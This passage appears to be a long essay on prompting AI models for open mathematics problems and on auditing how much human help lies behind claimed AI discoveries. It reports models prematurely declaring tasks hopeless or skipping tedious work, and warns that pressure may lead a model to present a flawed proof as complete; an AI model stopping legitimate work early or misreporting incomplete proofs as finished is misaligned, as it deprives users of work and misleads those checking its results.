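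Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, says that most results came from one agent and one prompt. There was at least one notable exception, OpenAI's proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. It didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more than three hours of computing. OpenAI used the same model for a small effort on each of thousands of problems and a much larger effort on a few of the hardest. Starting with the small effort is sensible for anyone with a list of problems. But OpenAI's results don't show that the larger effort was necessary, since nobody has reported how the single agent did on Navier–Stokes.

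An earlier OpenAI release of ten results from a version of its Astra model gives less information. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that OpenAI said each result cost under $2,000, but did not publish the prompts or say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on and failed to solve.

### Fifty words for an Erdős problem

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a Paul Erdős problem that had been open for about 60 years. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he got the proof from one prompt. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another. Erdős gave each set a score, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over every number *a* in the set. He conjectured that the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest number in the set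 grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis, had tried to prove this one and got stuck.

A commenter posted Price's prompt in the Hacker News discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. It has about 50 words, not counting the problem itself. Price tells the model not to search the internet and says the request tests how well it can craft novel and creative proofs. He asks for a full proof or disproof that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions, and ends by reminding the model that the argument may need creative elements. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

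A longer prompt written by an expert might have made success less likely. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves, which he called "a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead used a formula well known in related areas. An expert who listed promising approaches, as OpenAI did for the cycle double cover conjecture, would probably have put the standard moves first.

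One commenter thought the ban on searching was the key, since the model might otherwise have concluded that nobody could solve the problem. Another wondered whether the call for unconventional ideas had helped. The word "test" may also have helped, because test questions usually have answers. OpenAI more directly instructed the model to assume that a proof exists.

Several users then tried the prompt. For one, GPT-5.5 Pro returned a proof of a slightly stronger statement after 17 minutes. Another user's Pro run took 20 minutes, but that user didn't know enough mathematics to tell whether the answer was right. A third got an answer with no visible thinking, and a fourth, on the free plan, didn't get close to a solution. These reports are unchecked and were made after the solution was public. They fit the view that the model matters more than the wording, because the same prompt failed with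 the weaker model on the free plan, but one failure is weak evidence.

Price's prompt contains no checking instructions because other people did the checking. He sent the output to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics student at Cambridge, who recognised that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman described the raw proof as "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao have since shortened the proof. Price regularly gave the model Erdős problems to see what came back, and Scientific American doesn't report how many of those attempts failed.

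It is less clear whether a short prompt was enough to disprove the unit distance conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* attributes the disproof to "a straightforward query to a chatbot". But according to the second-hand account mentioned earlier, a model wrote that query. If so, the person may have typed a short prompt while the model that solved the problem received a long one.

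### When an answer is easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map can be undone in a small region around every point, it can be undone everywhere. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that this is false in three dimensions. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes his casual post on X and says he used Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in the proof checker Isabelle. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

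Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes the map out in full. With the variables renamed, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point. A routine calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map can be undone near every point. Finding the map was much harder. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while each of the map's three parts has only 120 coefficients to choose. Tao therefore thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

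The announcement contained little about the prompt, as Brad Klee complained the same day in *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)*, a mailing-list discussion. So the case can't show how long a prompt Fable needed, but it does show why some problems need less prompting. A computer algebra program can reject a false counterexample in seconds, so a prompt for such a search doesn't need a list of tempting errors or a team of auditors. A search for a proof has no such quick check. Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, so most were of this harder kind.

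### Five messages to Claude

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) includes one researcher's messages with their original typing errors. The researcher had built a scaffold that let Claude Mythos Preview propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, and asked it to improve on the best published analysis of simplified versions of a standard cipher. The first runs produced nothing. Claude wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher, and that the outcome would not change unless the researcher chose another target.

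The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and that they need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote the scaffold to include an instruction to search for novel ideas, and some new ideas followed. Next, the researcher asked why Claude wasn't working on a harder version of the cipher, since the point was to improve on existing approaches.

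Over the next three days the researcher sent only three substantive messages. After a few hours Claude was still trying simple methods, so the researcher asked for new ones, worthy of a top researcher. The next morning Claude wanted to switch to another cipher, and the researcher refused. In the last message, sent that night, the researcher said they were "not looking for low hanging fruit". Three days later Claude had the central idea, and after a few more days and one billion output tokens in all, it had a finished result. The work took about a week and cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

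The published text of the five messages totals about 90 words and contains no mathematics. *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026) remarks that the operator contributed nothing particularly helpful beyond "keep trying". This understates what the messages did. Four of the five set or defended the goal. They asked for a harder version and new methods, and ruled out easy findings and a change of target. A long prompt does the same with its list of results that don't count. The researcher wrote that list piece by piece, each time after seeing how Claude was falling short.

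A short message had led Claude to rewrite the scaffold that instructed the agents, so they worked from a longer set of instructions that the model had written for itself, as well as from the researcher's words. In the session that produced the central idea, Claude began by reading what earlier agents had discovered and the criticisms of it.

In a second project described in the same post, the encouragement came from another agent. Human guidance was again non-technical, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas. Two agents looked into the same idea. The first prematurely rejected it as infeasible, much like Claude's first response to the researcher. The second found a way to make the mathematics work without encouragement from a person, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The project took about 60 hours and also cost roughly $100,000.

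### Do models underrate themselves?

In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke (2026) concludes from the Mythos case that awkward wording matters little if a model is capable of the task, and that the real skill is knowing what models are good at. He also concludes that models often stop because they wrongly believe a task is beyond them. He doesn't mean belief in the full human sense, and the word can stand here for whatever leads a model to predict failure and act on that prediction.

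Goedecke has seen the same pattern in much simpler tasks. Older models, asked to count from zero to one hundred, would write out the first ten numbers and then skip to the end. Early coding agents told to review every file in a project would look at a few and give up. The model DeepSeek-R1 declined to write out all 1,023 moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Goedecke says models now mostly do such chores reliably, and he expects the reluctance to fade in research too, as models come across reports of AI discoveries. Until then, he recommends telling the model that you want the hard result, refusing an easier one, and assuring it that it is more capable than it thinks.

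In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball's comment that models tend to underestimate their own capabilities. Ball assumes the cause is training text about what ChatGPT could do in 2023 and 2024. Another commenter gave Fable the list of ten problems that Astra had solved and asked what process could have produced the list. Fable's leading guess was that it came from a fictional scenario about superhuman AI mathematics.

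Goedecke's two conclusions seem to conflict, since encouragement is itself a matter of wording, but they are consistent if he means that only the content of the wording matters, not its style. The researcher's typing errors did no visible harm, while the refusal to change the target kept Claude on the problem it later solved. The claim about style may still be too strong, because *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) warns that results may depend on fine details of the first prompt and the follow-ups. However, that paper tested an older model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to these details.

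Corner-cutting could explain the same behaviour. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for students, the MIT mathematician Etingof (2026) says that models are "hard-wired to cut corners" to save resources. A model that skips from 10 to 99 may be avoiding a tedious task it could easily do. Goedecke concedes a related point, that it is hard to tell a mistaken belief from some awareness of a limit on output length.

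If the October model had predicted failure on each of the 4,000 problems, it would have been right more than 90% of the time. It should still have attempted them, because a 9% chance of a publishable result on an important problem is well worth a few hundred dollars. A user can therefore ask for a serious attempt without claiming that the model will succeed. Insisting that it can succeed is riskier, because this may push it to present a flawed proof as complete.

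### Belief, effort or running time

Encouragement could work in at least three ways, and each predicts a different result in an experiment.

| What encouragement changes | What an experiment should then show |
|---|---|
| Belief: whether the model makes a serious attempt at all | The effect disappears if the model doesn't recognise the problem as a famous open one. True information about what AI has solved works as well as praise. |
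| Effort: which ideas the model tries and what it accepts as good enough | Encouraged runs do better than others that use the same number of tokens. Ruling out easy results works better than praise. |
| Running time: only how long the model continues | The single word "continue" works just as well. The advantage disappears when all runs use the same number of tokens. |

Running time alone could produce impressive stories about encouragement. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding the central idea in any given hour, regardless of what anyone says to it. Its chance of success is 2% if it stops after two hours and 52% if someone keeps it working for 72. The person sending encouragement would naturally credit it for the success, even though a program that sent "continue" would have done as well.

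The Mythos case fits all three explanations. Claude first called the task hopeless, then began looking for new ideas after one message, which suggests that its belief about the task mattered. The later messages raised the standard for success, which should affect how hard it tried. The run also lasted for days and used a billion tokens, which could itself explain the result. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison run with neutral messages, and the researcher changed the target along the way.

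Price's prompt contains no praise and no follow-up. He banned searches, which kept the model from looking up whether the problem was open. The belief explanation would recommend such a ban, but the model may have known the problem from its training. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt combined all three by telling the model to assume a proof exists, banning partial results and setting an eight-hour minimum. Scientific American summed up that prompt as telling the model to believe in itself, whereas Sutherland's explanation was effort.

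Encouragement often comes with hints, which makes its effect even harder to isolate. Some of the prompts that Google DeepMind released for AlphaEvolve include wishes of good luck and the phrase "I believe in you", but they also include the statement that better constructions are possible. This information about the mathematics could help a model even if the encouragement has no effect.

The easiest explanation to test for why encouragement helps is that it makes the model work longer. If "continue" or a higher effort setting gives the same improvement, the encouragement doesn't need refining. If the model continues but keeps returning easy results, the user should specify in the next message which results don't count.

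### Iterating without a very long chat

In Etingof's experience, one pass is usually not enough for a difficult question. The October release doesn't contradict this, since most of its 4,000 problems remained unsolved. He advises users to study the output, point out mistakes and ask for more detail where they need it, over several rounds. This requires understanding the mathematics, unlike telling the model to "keep going". He also suggests asking from the start for a solution that can be checked, with lemmas, examples and possible points of failure.

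He warns against very long chats because models have trouble with large amounts of earlier text, and providers may charge for re-reading all of it after every message. Suppose each exchange adds 10,000 tokens. Over 20 exchanges in one chat, the model re-reads 1.9 million tokens. If the user starts a new chat after every five exchanges, with a 2,000-token summary of the work so far, the total falls to under 600,000, including the reading needed to write the summaries. Some systems let users avoid the re-reading charge, but the models still have trouble with long chats.

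Etingof recommends asking for a summary at a natural break and starting a new chat from it. Each chat should keep to one topic. A summary can carry a mistake forward, so it should separate the model's proven results from its conjectures.

For expensive models, he suggests first asking a cheaper mode to repeat the question back, which costs almost nothing and can reveal a misread definition before an hour-long run. He also recommends giving a finished proof to a second model, telling it that you are sceptical, and passing its objections back to the first until the two agree or the first reports that it has no proof. He does this to avoid reading bad proofs, but cautions that agreement between two or three models is not strong evidence, since they may miss the same errors, so a person still has to check the proofs that remain.

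### When to start short and what to add

Start with a short prompt if you can state the problem exactly and have some way of rejecting wrong answers. The following version is a starting point that nobody has tested:

> Problem: STATEMENT WITH ALL DEFINITIONS. Make a serious attempt at a complete proof or disproof. Special cases, weaker statements and reductions to unproved conjectures do not count. If you do not succeed, say so and name the exact missing step.

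A short prompt is worth running several times in separate sessions before building anything larger. In the second First Proof batch, a team could have run the bare model 27 to 41 times for the price of one run with an academic scaffold. Further attempts become less valuable, though. If there is a 50% chance that a problem is within the model's reach, and each attempt at a problem within reach has a 10% chance of success, the first attempt has a 5% chance of success. After ten failures, the chance that the problem is within reach has fallen to 26%, and the next attempt has a 2.6% chance of success. By then, the failed attempts are more useful for deciding what to do next than another identical run would be.

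| What the first runs look like | What to do next |
|---|---|
| The model says the problem is open or impossible and stops | Ask once more for a serious attempt. If it stops again, leave out the problem's name. |
| It stops early with most of its budget left | Reply "continue", raise the effort setting or run it in a loop. |
| It solves an easier version or offers a partial result | Write a longer prompt, with tested definitions and a list of what doesn't count. |
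| The drafts improve from one session to the next | Keep revising, with summaries and fresh sessions. |
| Separate runs all get stuck on the same approach | Use a scaffold that starts agents on different ideas and keeps them apart. |
| The model produces more plausible proofs than you can read | Add a separate checker, and Lean where possible. |
| The runs fail in unrelated ways and get no closer | Choose another problem or wait for a stronger model. |

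A longer prompt is the remedy in only one of these rows, where the model is solving the wrong problem. In two rows, the remedy is a scaffold or extra checking. Making one change at a time and rerunning the same problem shows which change caused an improvement.

A longer prompt is justified from the first run if the problem has an easy variant that a model could mistake for the original, as when "cycle" may or may not allow repeated edges, or if a run is so expensive that you can afford only one. In both cases, an hour spent on definitions and success conditions is well worth it to avoid a week of computing on the wrong question.

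## Counting the help that people and prompts supplied

People help a model when they spend an hour on a prompt's definitions, comment halfway through a run, or choose to publish the fourth attempt instead of the first. Companies tend to summarize such help with phrases like "limited human supervision" or "only high-level direction", which can cover very different amounts of help. To judge a claim that a model solved a problem on its own, readers need a list of what people supplied and when.

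### An audit in seven rows

Help can enter at seven points between the choice of a problem and the final edit.

| Channel | What to ask | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Who chose it, and what else did the team try? | A dated list of every problem attempted |
| Direction of truth | Did anyone tell the model whether the statement is true? | The exact first prompt and the prompts to subagents |
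| Suggested methods | Did anyone name an approach, a theorem or a promising earlier attempt? | All prompts, searched for mathematics that is not in the problem statement |
| Supplied literature | What could the model read? | Attached files, search logs and the end date of the training data |
| Feedback between attempts | Who told the model that something was wrong, and how precisely? | A complete transcript with times |
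| Selection of the best output | How many outputs were there, and who picked one? | All outputs, including the rejected ones |
| Repair of the write-up | Did anyone fix the mathematics while editing? | The raw output, compared with the published version |

An auditor can check a result by copying out the company's own sentence about autonomy, then filling in each row in order with "none", a short description of the help, or "not disclosed". "None" is justified only if the surviving record would have shown any help. One document can fill several rows. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt, for example, assumes a proof exists, names kinds of approach and restricts searches. The auditor can then rewrite the company's sentence so that the seven entries support everything in it.

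### OpenAI's help in the first round of First Proof

First Proof is a good case for practising this audit because its organisers ran three rounds and tightened the rules after the first. In February 2026 they published ten problems with unpublished solutions and gave everyone a week to try them. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to know what AI systems could do "without an expert in the loop", but they set no formal grading scheme. *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) later presented the organisers' own solutions and discussed the best answers they had obtained from public AI systems before the round began.

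OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged five of the proofs likely to be correct (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). It had also thought its proof for problem 2 was likely to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several more proofs were still under review.

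The choice of problem is the easiest row to fill. The organisers picked the problems and OpenAI published an attempt at each one, so readers can see how many went unsolved. On methods, OpenAI says it sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. The model may have come up with those strategies itself, but someone had to recognise which ones deserved another try, and on a hard problem that judgement can be a large part of the work.

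OpenAI also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them. It says it did this to make the reasoning easier to verify. But a request to clarify a particular step also shows the model where an expert has doubts. If the step contained a gap, the model may have filled it only because of the request. A transcript would show whether the first version already included the argument for that step.

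For some problems, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of being correct, a reliable judge choosing from three will have a correct proof 78% of the time. The judge adds no mathematics to the proof, but a user without one would get a correct proof only 40% of the time.

People also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, so the feedback and write-up rows both need an entry. The rows for direction and literature stay "not disclosed" because OpenAI's account covers neither. The attempts weren't repeated trials of one fixed system, because the model was still being trained. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says it solved problems 9 and 10 at first and more as training continued, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

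The challenge barred human help, but according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers didn't keep clear records of the transcripts, so nobody can fill the gaps now. OpenAI conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". If the five proofs are correct, they show what the model could do with mathematicians supervising it. It is still unknown how many problems it would have solved alone, which was the organisers' question.

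Other teams' claims need the same care. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report AI solutions to problems 3 and 10, which were still under audit when they wrote, and conclude that "one prompt isn't enough". Google DeepMind's Aletheia was credited with solving six problems. A blog post mostly written by Google's chatbot Gemini, *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, quotes DeepMind's paper as basing this figure on "a best-of-2 evaluation", with Aletheia running on two base models. Choosing the better of two proofs after experts have read both counts as help from the selection channel, even if nobody intervened in the runs.

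The post also accuses DeepMind of giving away the method for problem 10, because the prompt names a particular technique for solving linear equations. But the sentence that names it reads like part of the question. An auditor would check this by comparing the prompt with the problem as the organisers posed it. If the organisers' version already included the hint, every team received it, so it would be no reason to mark down DeepMind alone.

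### Prompts that imitate the manual exchanges

OpenAI later added an appendix with prompt patterns meant to simulate what its researchers had done by hand. The blog post quotes three templates. The first asks the model to solve the problem by a given approach and has a blank labelled "idea". The second asks for a careful check that lists any gaps the model can't easily fix and marks the proof as correct or not. The third returns the model's solution, tells it that a referee has found problems, and asks it to address them rigorously. Together they form a loop much like Huang and Yang's, except that it starts from a stated idea.

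The ideas that fill the blank are part of the search if a program has one copy of the model suggest them and another try them, but they belong in the row for suggested methods if a mathematician types them in. The blog post is written as if a mathematician supplied them, but the quoted text doesn't establish this. OpenAI calls the setup "programmatic" and "problem-independent", which suggests a program filled the blank. It is also unclear whether the "referee" is a person or the checking template.

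The templates can't replace the missing transcripts. OpenAI says in the appendix that people directed the work on the published proofs manually, and that it tried the templates only after the deadline. It expected the templates to produce "results of roughly equivalent quality", but The Stack reports that it had tested the technique on only one of the proofs. That is far too few to support the expectation, especially since the researchers already knew which problems their model could solve.

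### What one bit can do

Telling a model that a conjecture is true seems like very little help. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and it carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the model already gives the conjecture a 90% chance of being true, telling it so conveys log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

Telling a team that a conjecture is true can still save a lot of work. Suppose the proof takes 100 agent-hours to find. A team that splits its agents evenly between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample will need 200 agent-hours, because half of them are looking for something that doesn't exist. With the hint, it needs only 100. A team that would have put 90% of its agents on the proof anyway saves only about 11 agent-hours.

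Now suppose the conjecture is false and a counterexample also takes 100 agent-hours to find. The evenly divided team finds it after 200 agent-hours, while a team told to find a proof never succeeds.

An auditor should record whether the person who suggested a direction knew it was right. The organisers of a test with unpublished solutions do know, so a direction in the prompt gives away part of the answer. On an open problem, the same direction is only a guess because nobody knows the answer, but if it turns out to be right, it saves as much work as real information would.

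Hints about methods can save more work. Naming the right one of 16 equally plausible approaches conveys four bits of information, and it can cut the work to a sixteenth if a team would otherwise pursue all 16 in parallel. Because such a hint may be three words long, the number of words people typed or hours they spent is a poor measure of their help.

### Expert advice in AlphaEvolve's prompts

Valuable help from people can take little time. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that revises programs to improve their scores, to look for good mathematical constructions across a large collection of problems. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, and they could study many problems without extensive expert supervision of each.

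They also found that good expert advice in the prompt nearly always clearly improved the results. This is a judgement from experience with many problems, and they don't give the size of the effect, but the four are well placed to make it. The two findings are consistent, because an expert may need only a few minutes to write down which kind of construction is promising, after years of learning to tell. A report that mentions only "a few hours of set-up" is accurate but omits this advice, the most useful thing the expert contributed.

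Some help comes before the first prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a study in which 11 outside mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems of their choice. Each began with a 45-minute session in which the researchers running the study helped to formulate the first question, and had unrestricted access after that. A log that started with the first prompt would contain a well-posed question but no record of the researchers' help in formulating it.

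### How the second round closed most of the channels

For the second round, between March and June 2026, the organisers accepted only systems they could run themselves on publicly available models, and they ran every query. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, it had been hard in the first round to separate the AI's work from mathematicians' coaxing. The organisers tested GPT-5.5 Pro and three academic scaffolds, one from UCLA, one from Princeton, and one from ETH Zurich with Aarhus University.

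With no company staff in the process, nobody could steer the systems between attempts, pick the best of several answers or tidy up the proofs. The academic teams could still write prompts and design checks in advance, but only general ones, since they hadn't seen the problems. Any advice that works for ten unknown problems from different fields is part of the system rather than help with a particular proof.

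Referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Abouzaid and colleagues gave them four grades: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, requiring major revisions, or rejected. The first two counted as basically correct. Some proofs were so borderline that the totals are ranges (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, which could consult a "council" of other models when GPT-5.5 Pro got stuck, solved six or seven.

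Ten problems are too few to draw a strong conclusion from this difference. If the scaffold solved everything GPT-5.5 Pro did and two more problems, the comparison would rest on those two. If two equally good systems differed on two problems, there would be a one-in-four chance that both favoured the scaffold. The council was also expensive. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, told Howlett that in some cases the systems cost almost $1,000 to run and still gave a wrong answer.

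The systems could still draw on published work. They were good at finding obscure references, but Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, complained that many citations were missing and said that in a human's work "one might call it plagiarism". An uncited source makes a proof look more original than it is, and only a log of what the system read can correct this.

Such logs have become more important because the referees' reports are now public. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the reports to test programs that look for errors in proofs. Its agents can search the web, so the researchers blocked the First Proof website and GitHub and inspected the list of sites the agents visited. They also dropped one of the four systems, whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. These choices give clearer answers for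 testing graders, but scores on the remaining solutions don't measure how difficult the original round was.

### A third round with penalties for wrong proofs

The organisers published a third round on 14 October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. Each system had 24 hours to work on all ten without human help. *From Solvers to Research* notes that an incorrect proof could now receive a negative score, while a blank or an openly partial result received zero. A system can therefore lose points if it submits ten confident proofs and leaves the referees to find the good ones.

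*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

| System | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege, a skill for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize, built on open-weight models | 0 |

Siege submitted solutions to only five problems, three of them correct, and abstained on the other five. Those abstentions would look like a weakness in a count of solved problems, although a referee would see them as good judgement. ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean had web search and the other two systems didn't, so the literature row differs between systems even within one round.

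Pooling these results with June's would be a mistake because both the problems and the scoring changed. The increase from four or five correct answers with GPT-5.5 Pro to seven with GPT-6 Astra is consistent with a better model, but the new problems may also have been easier for models.

The Ansatz team ran its own scaffold on the October problems after the organisers had released the solutions. It removed the organisers' pre-registered statements from the input so that they couldn't point any session toward the intended answer. The grading was much weaker, though, because a second language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers and didn't review the proofs. A correct answer with a wrong argument could pass, so these scores don't belong in the table.

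### Two claims of autonomy from Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic made two claims of autonomy that an auditor would treat quite differently. It announced on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes an array of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that researchers had prompted around 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. Nobody yet knew what the enzymes do.

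Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had done research at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) that he had worked on the same system for four years. His team had often used Claude in this work and had given it important unpublished findings. Mestre suspected that this had helped train the model and that the discovery drew on his work. Hunt (2026) reports in an October article, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" but didn't allege deliberate copying, and that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

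Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them, according to the New York Times story that ran as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If both statements are correct, they rule out the two most direct ways information could have reached the agents from Copenhagen, including the training that Mestre suspected in September. But they don't establish how closely people guided the search, which belongs in the row for suggested methods. "High-level direction" could mean asking the agents to look for anything odd in a database, or it could mean asking them to look for repeats next to unfamiliar enzymes, which would have given them most of the discovery.

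The first prompts to the 950 agents, any later messages from the scientists, and the list of other candidates the agents proposed would largely settle how much people helped. If people picked this system from a long list because it looked interesting, they also contributed by selecting it. This evidence would not settle who found the system first, because agents can discover without help something that a team in Copenhagen already knows.

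Anthropic's other claim is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm's exponent has to grow in proportion to *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly. According to the provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

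This is a much better statement than "high-level direction". It gives a date and an amount of computation, and it separates the discovery from the write-up. Because the proof is in Lean, the result's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's account of how it was found. Still, "no human input" can't cover everything, since the model had to get the problem from somewhere. The statement also doesn't include the prompt or say how many other problems the model tried in the same way.

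The wording of that prompt could matter more than usual because many results in computer science assumed that the hypothesis was true. If the model assigned only a 10% probability to a faster algorithm existing, reliable news that one existed would have conveyed 3.3 bits, more than 20 times as much as news that none did. Anthropic couldn't have gotten such news from a published proof, but a request to find a fast algorithm, unlike a request to settle the question either way, would still have directed the model to work against the common assumption.

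Anthropic adds that an OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time. Near-simultaneous discovery does happen without copying, and it could also explain the enzyme case. But there, the unpublished findings had passed through a product of the company that made the discovery, so outsiders have more reason to ask for the record.

The account of Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is fuller. Anthropic names the person who wrote the prompts, Jarred Sumner, and says he isn't a mathematician. He asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. An auditor can write "none" for suggested methods with some confidence, because the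 account gives the substance of what Sumner typed and he would have had little mathematics to add.

### Is a good prompt mathematical work?

If the audit shows that people only wrote a careful prompt, whether the model solved the problem on its own depends partly on whether one counts the prompt as help.

There is a good case for calling prompt-writing mathematical work. Someone who writes down precisely what counts as a solution, which near-solutions don't count and where earlier proofs went wrong has to understand the problem well. Mathematicians give each other credit for less, as when a doctoral supervisor contributes to a thesis by picking a tractable question and suggesting a line of attack. Abouzaid and colleagues stress that a proof is only the last stage of research. Whoever wrote the prompt, or the papers behind it, did the earlier stages. If expert advice improves AlphaEvolve's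 results as reliably as Georgiev and colleagues say, the expert is supplying something the system lacks.

On the other hand, much of a long prompt is standard knowledge or instructions about how to work. A textbook writer doesn't become a co-discoverer of every theorem that relies on the book's definitions. Instructions to check each step or to keep trying would be the same for any problem, and Sumner could give them without knowing the mathematics. A proof is usually new because of one idea. If the prompt doesn't contain that idea, it seems odd to say the prompt's author had a part in it.

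The disagreement is easier to handle by classifying each sentence of the prompt separately. A sentence counts as engineering, however useful it is, if it would work equally well for an unrelated problem. It counts as preparation if it gives a definition or known theorem that any specialist would supply. It counts as mathematics if it suggests a specific approach that another specialist might not have thought of. If the proof follows that approach, the person who suggested it deserves a share of the credit.

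The credit a model deserves for a result can also differ from what the result shows about the model's capability. A researcher deciding whether to buy access to a model needs to know whether someone with ordinary knowledge of the field could have written the prompt. If so, the result is a fair guide to what the model will do for others, even if the original author spent a week on the wording. If the prompt contains an insight that only a few people could have had, the proof may be just as good, but most buyers shouldn't expect a similar one.

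## Testing whether the prompt made the difference

Whether a prompt's author deserves credit for a proof also depends on whether the model would have found the proof without the prompt. A single success, such as the cycle double cover run, shows only that a particular combination of model, text, agents and computing time can produce a proof. Scientific American wrote that all it took was "telling the artificial intelligence not to give up", which implies that the same model would have failed without that instruction. Nobody has reported a run that tests this.

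One success in one attempt is weak evidence even about how well the combination works. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of success runs from 2.5% to 100%, assuming there were no unreported failures. A three-line prompt's chance of success could be anywhere in the same range.

One long prompt became famous for supposedly making o3, an older OpenAI model, unusually good at working out where a photograph was taken. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke tested it on 200 images against a one-line request to think carefully about the location. The median error was 102 km with the famous prompt and 83 km with the single line. People who had tried only the long prompt had seen real successes, but o3 would probably have located most of those photographs without it.

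### Varying text, scaffold and budget separately

When two factors change together, an analysis can attribute an effect to the wrong one. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic problems in which longer proofs came with longer inputs. A first regression attributed most of the accuracy loss to input length and found no significant effect of proof length. The researchers then rebuilt the problems so that the same input could require a short or long proof, and found that input length and proof length both had significant effects of comparable size.

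Long research prompts have the same problem because they usually come with a team of agents and a large budget. A factorial experiment separates the effects of prompt, scaffold and budget by testing every combination. Two prompts, two scaffolds and two budgets make eight combinations, and the same version of the model attempts each problem under all eight. The results might look like this (the percentages of problems solved are invented).

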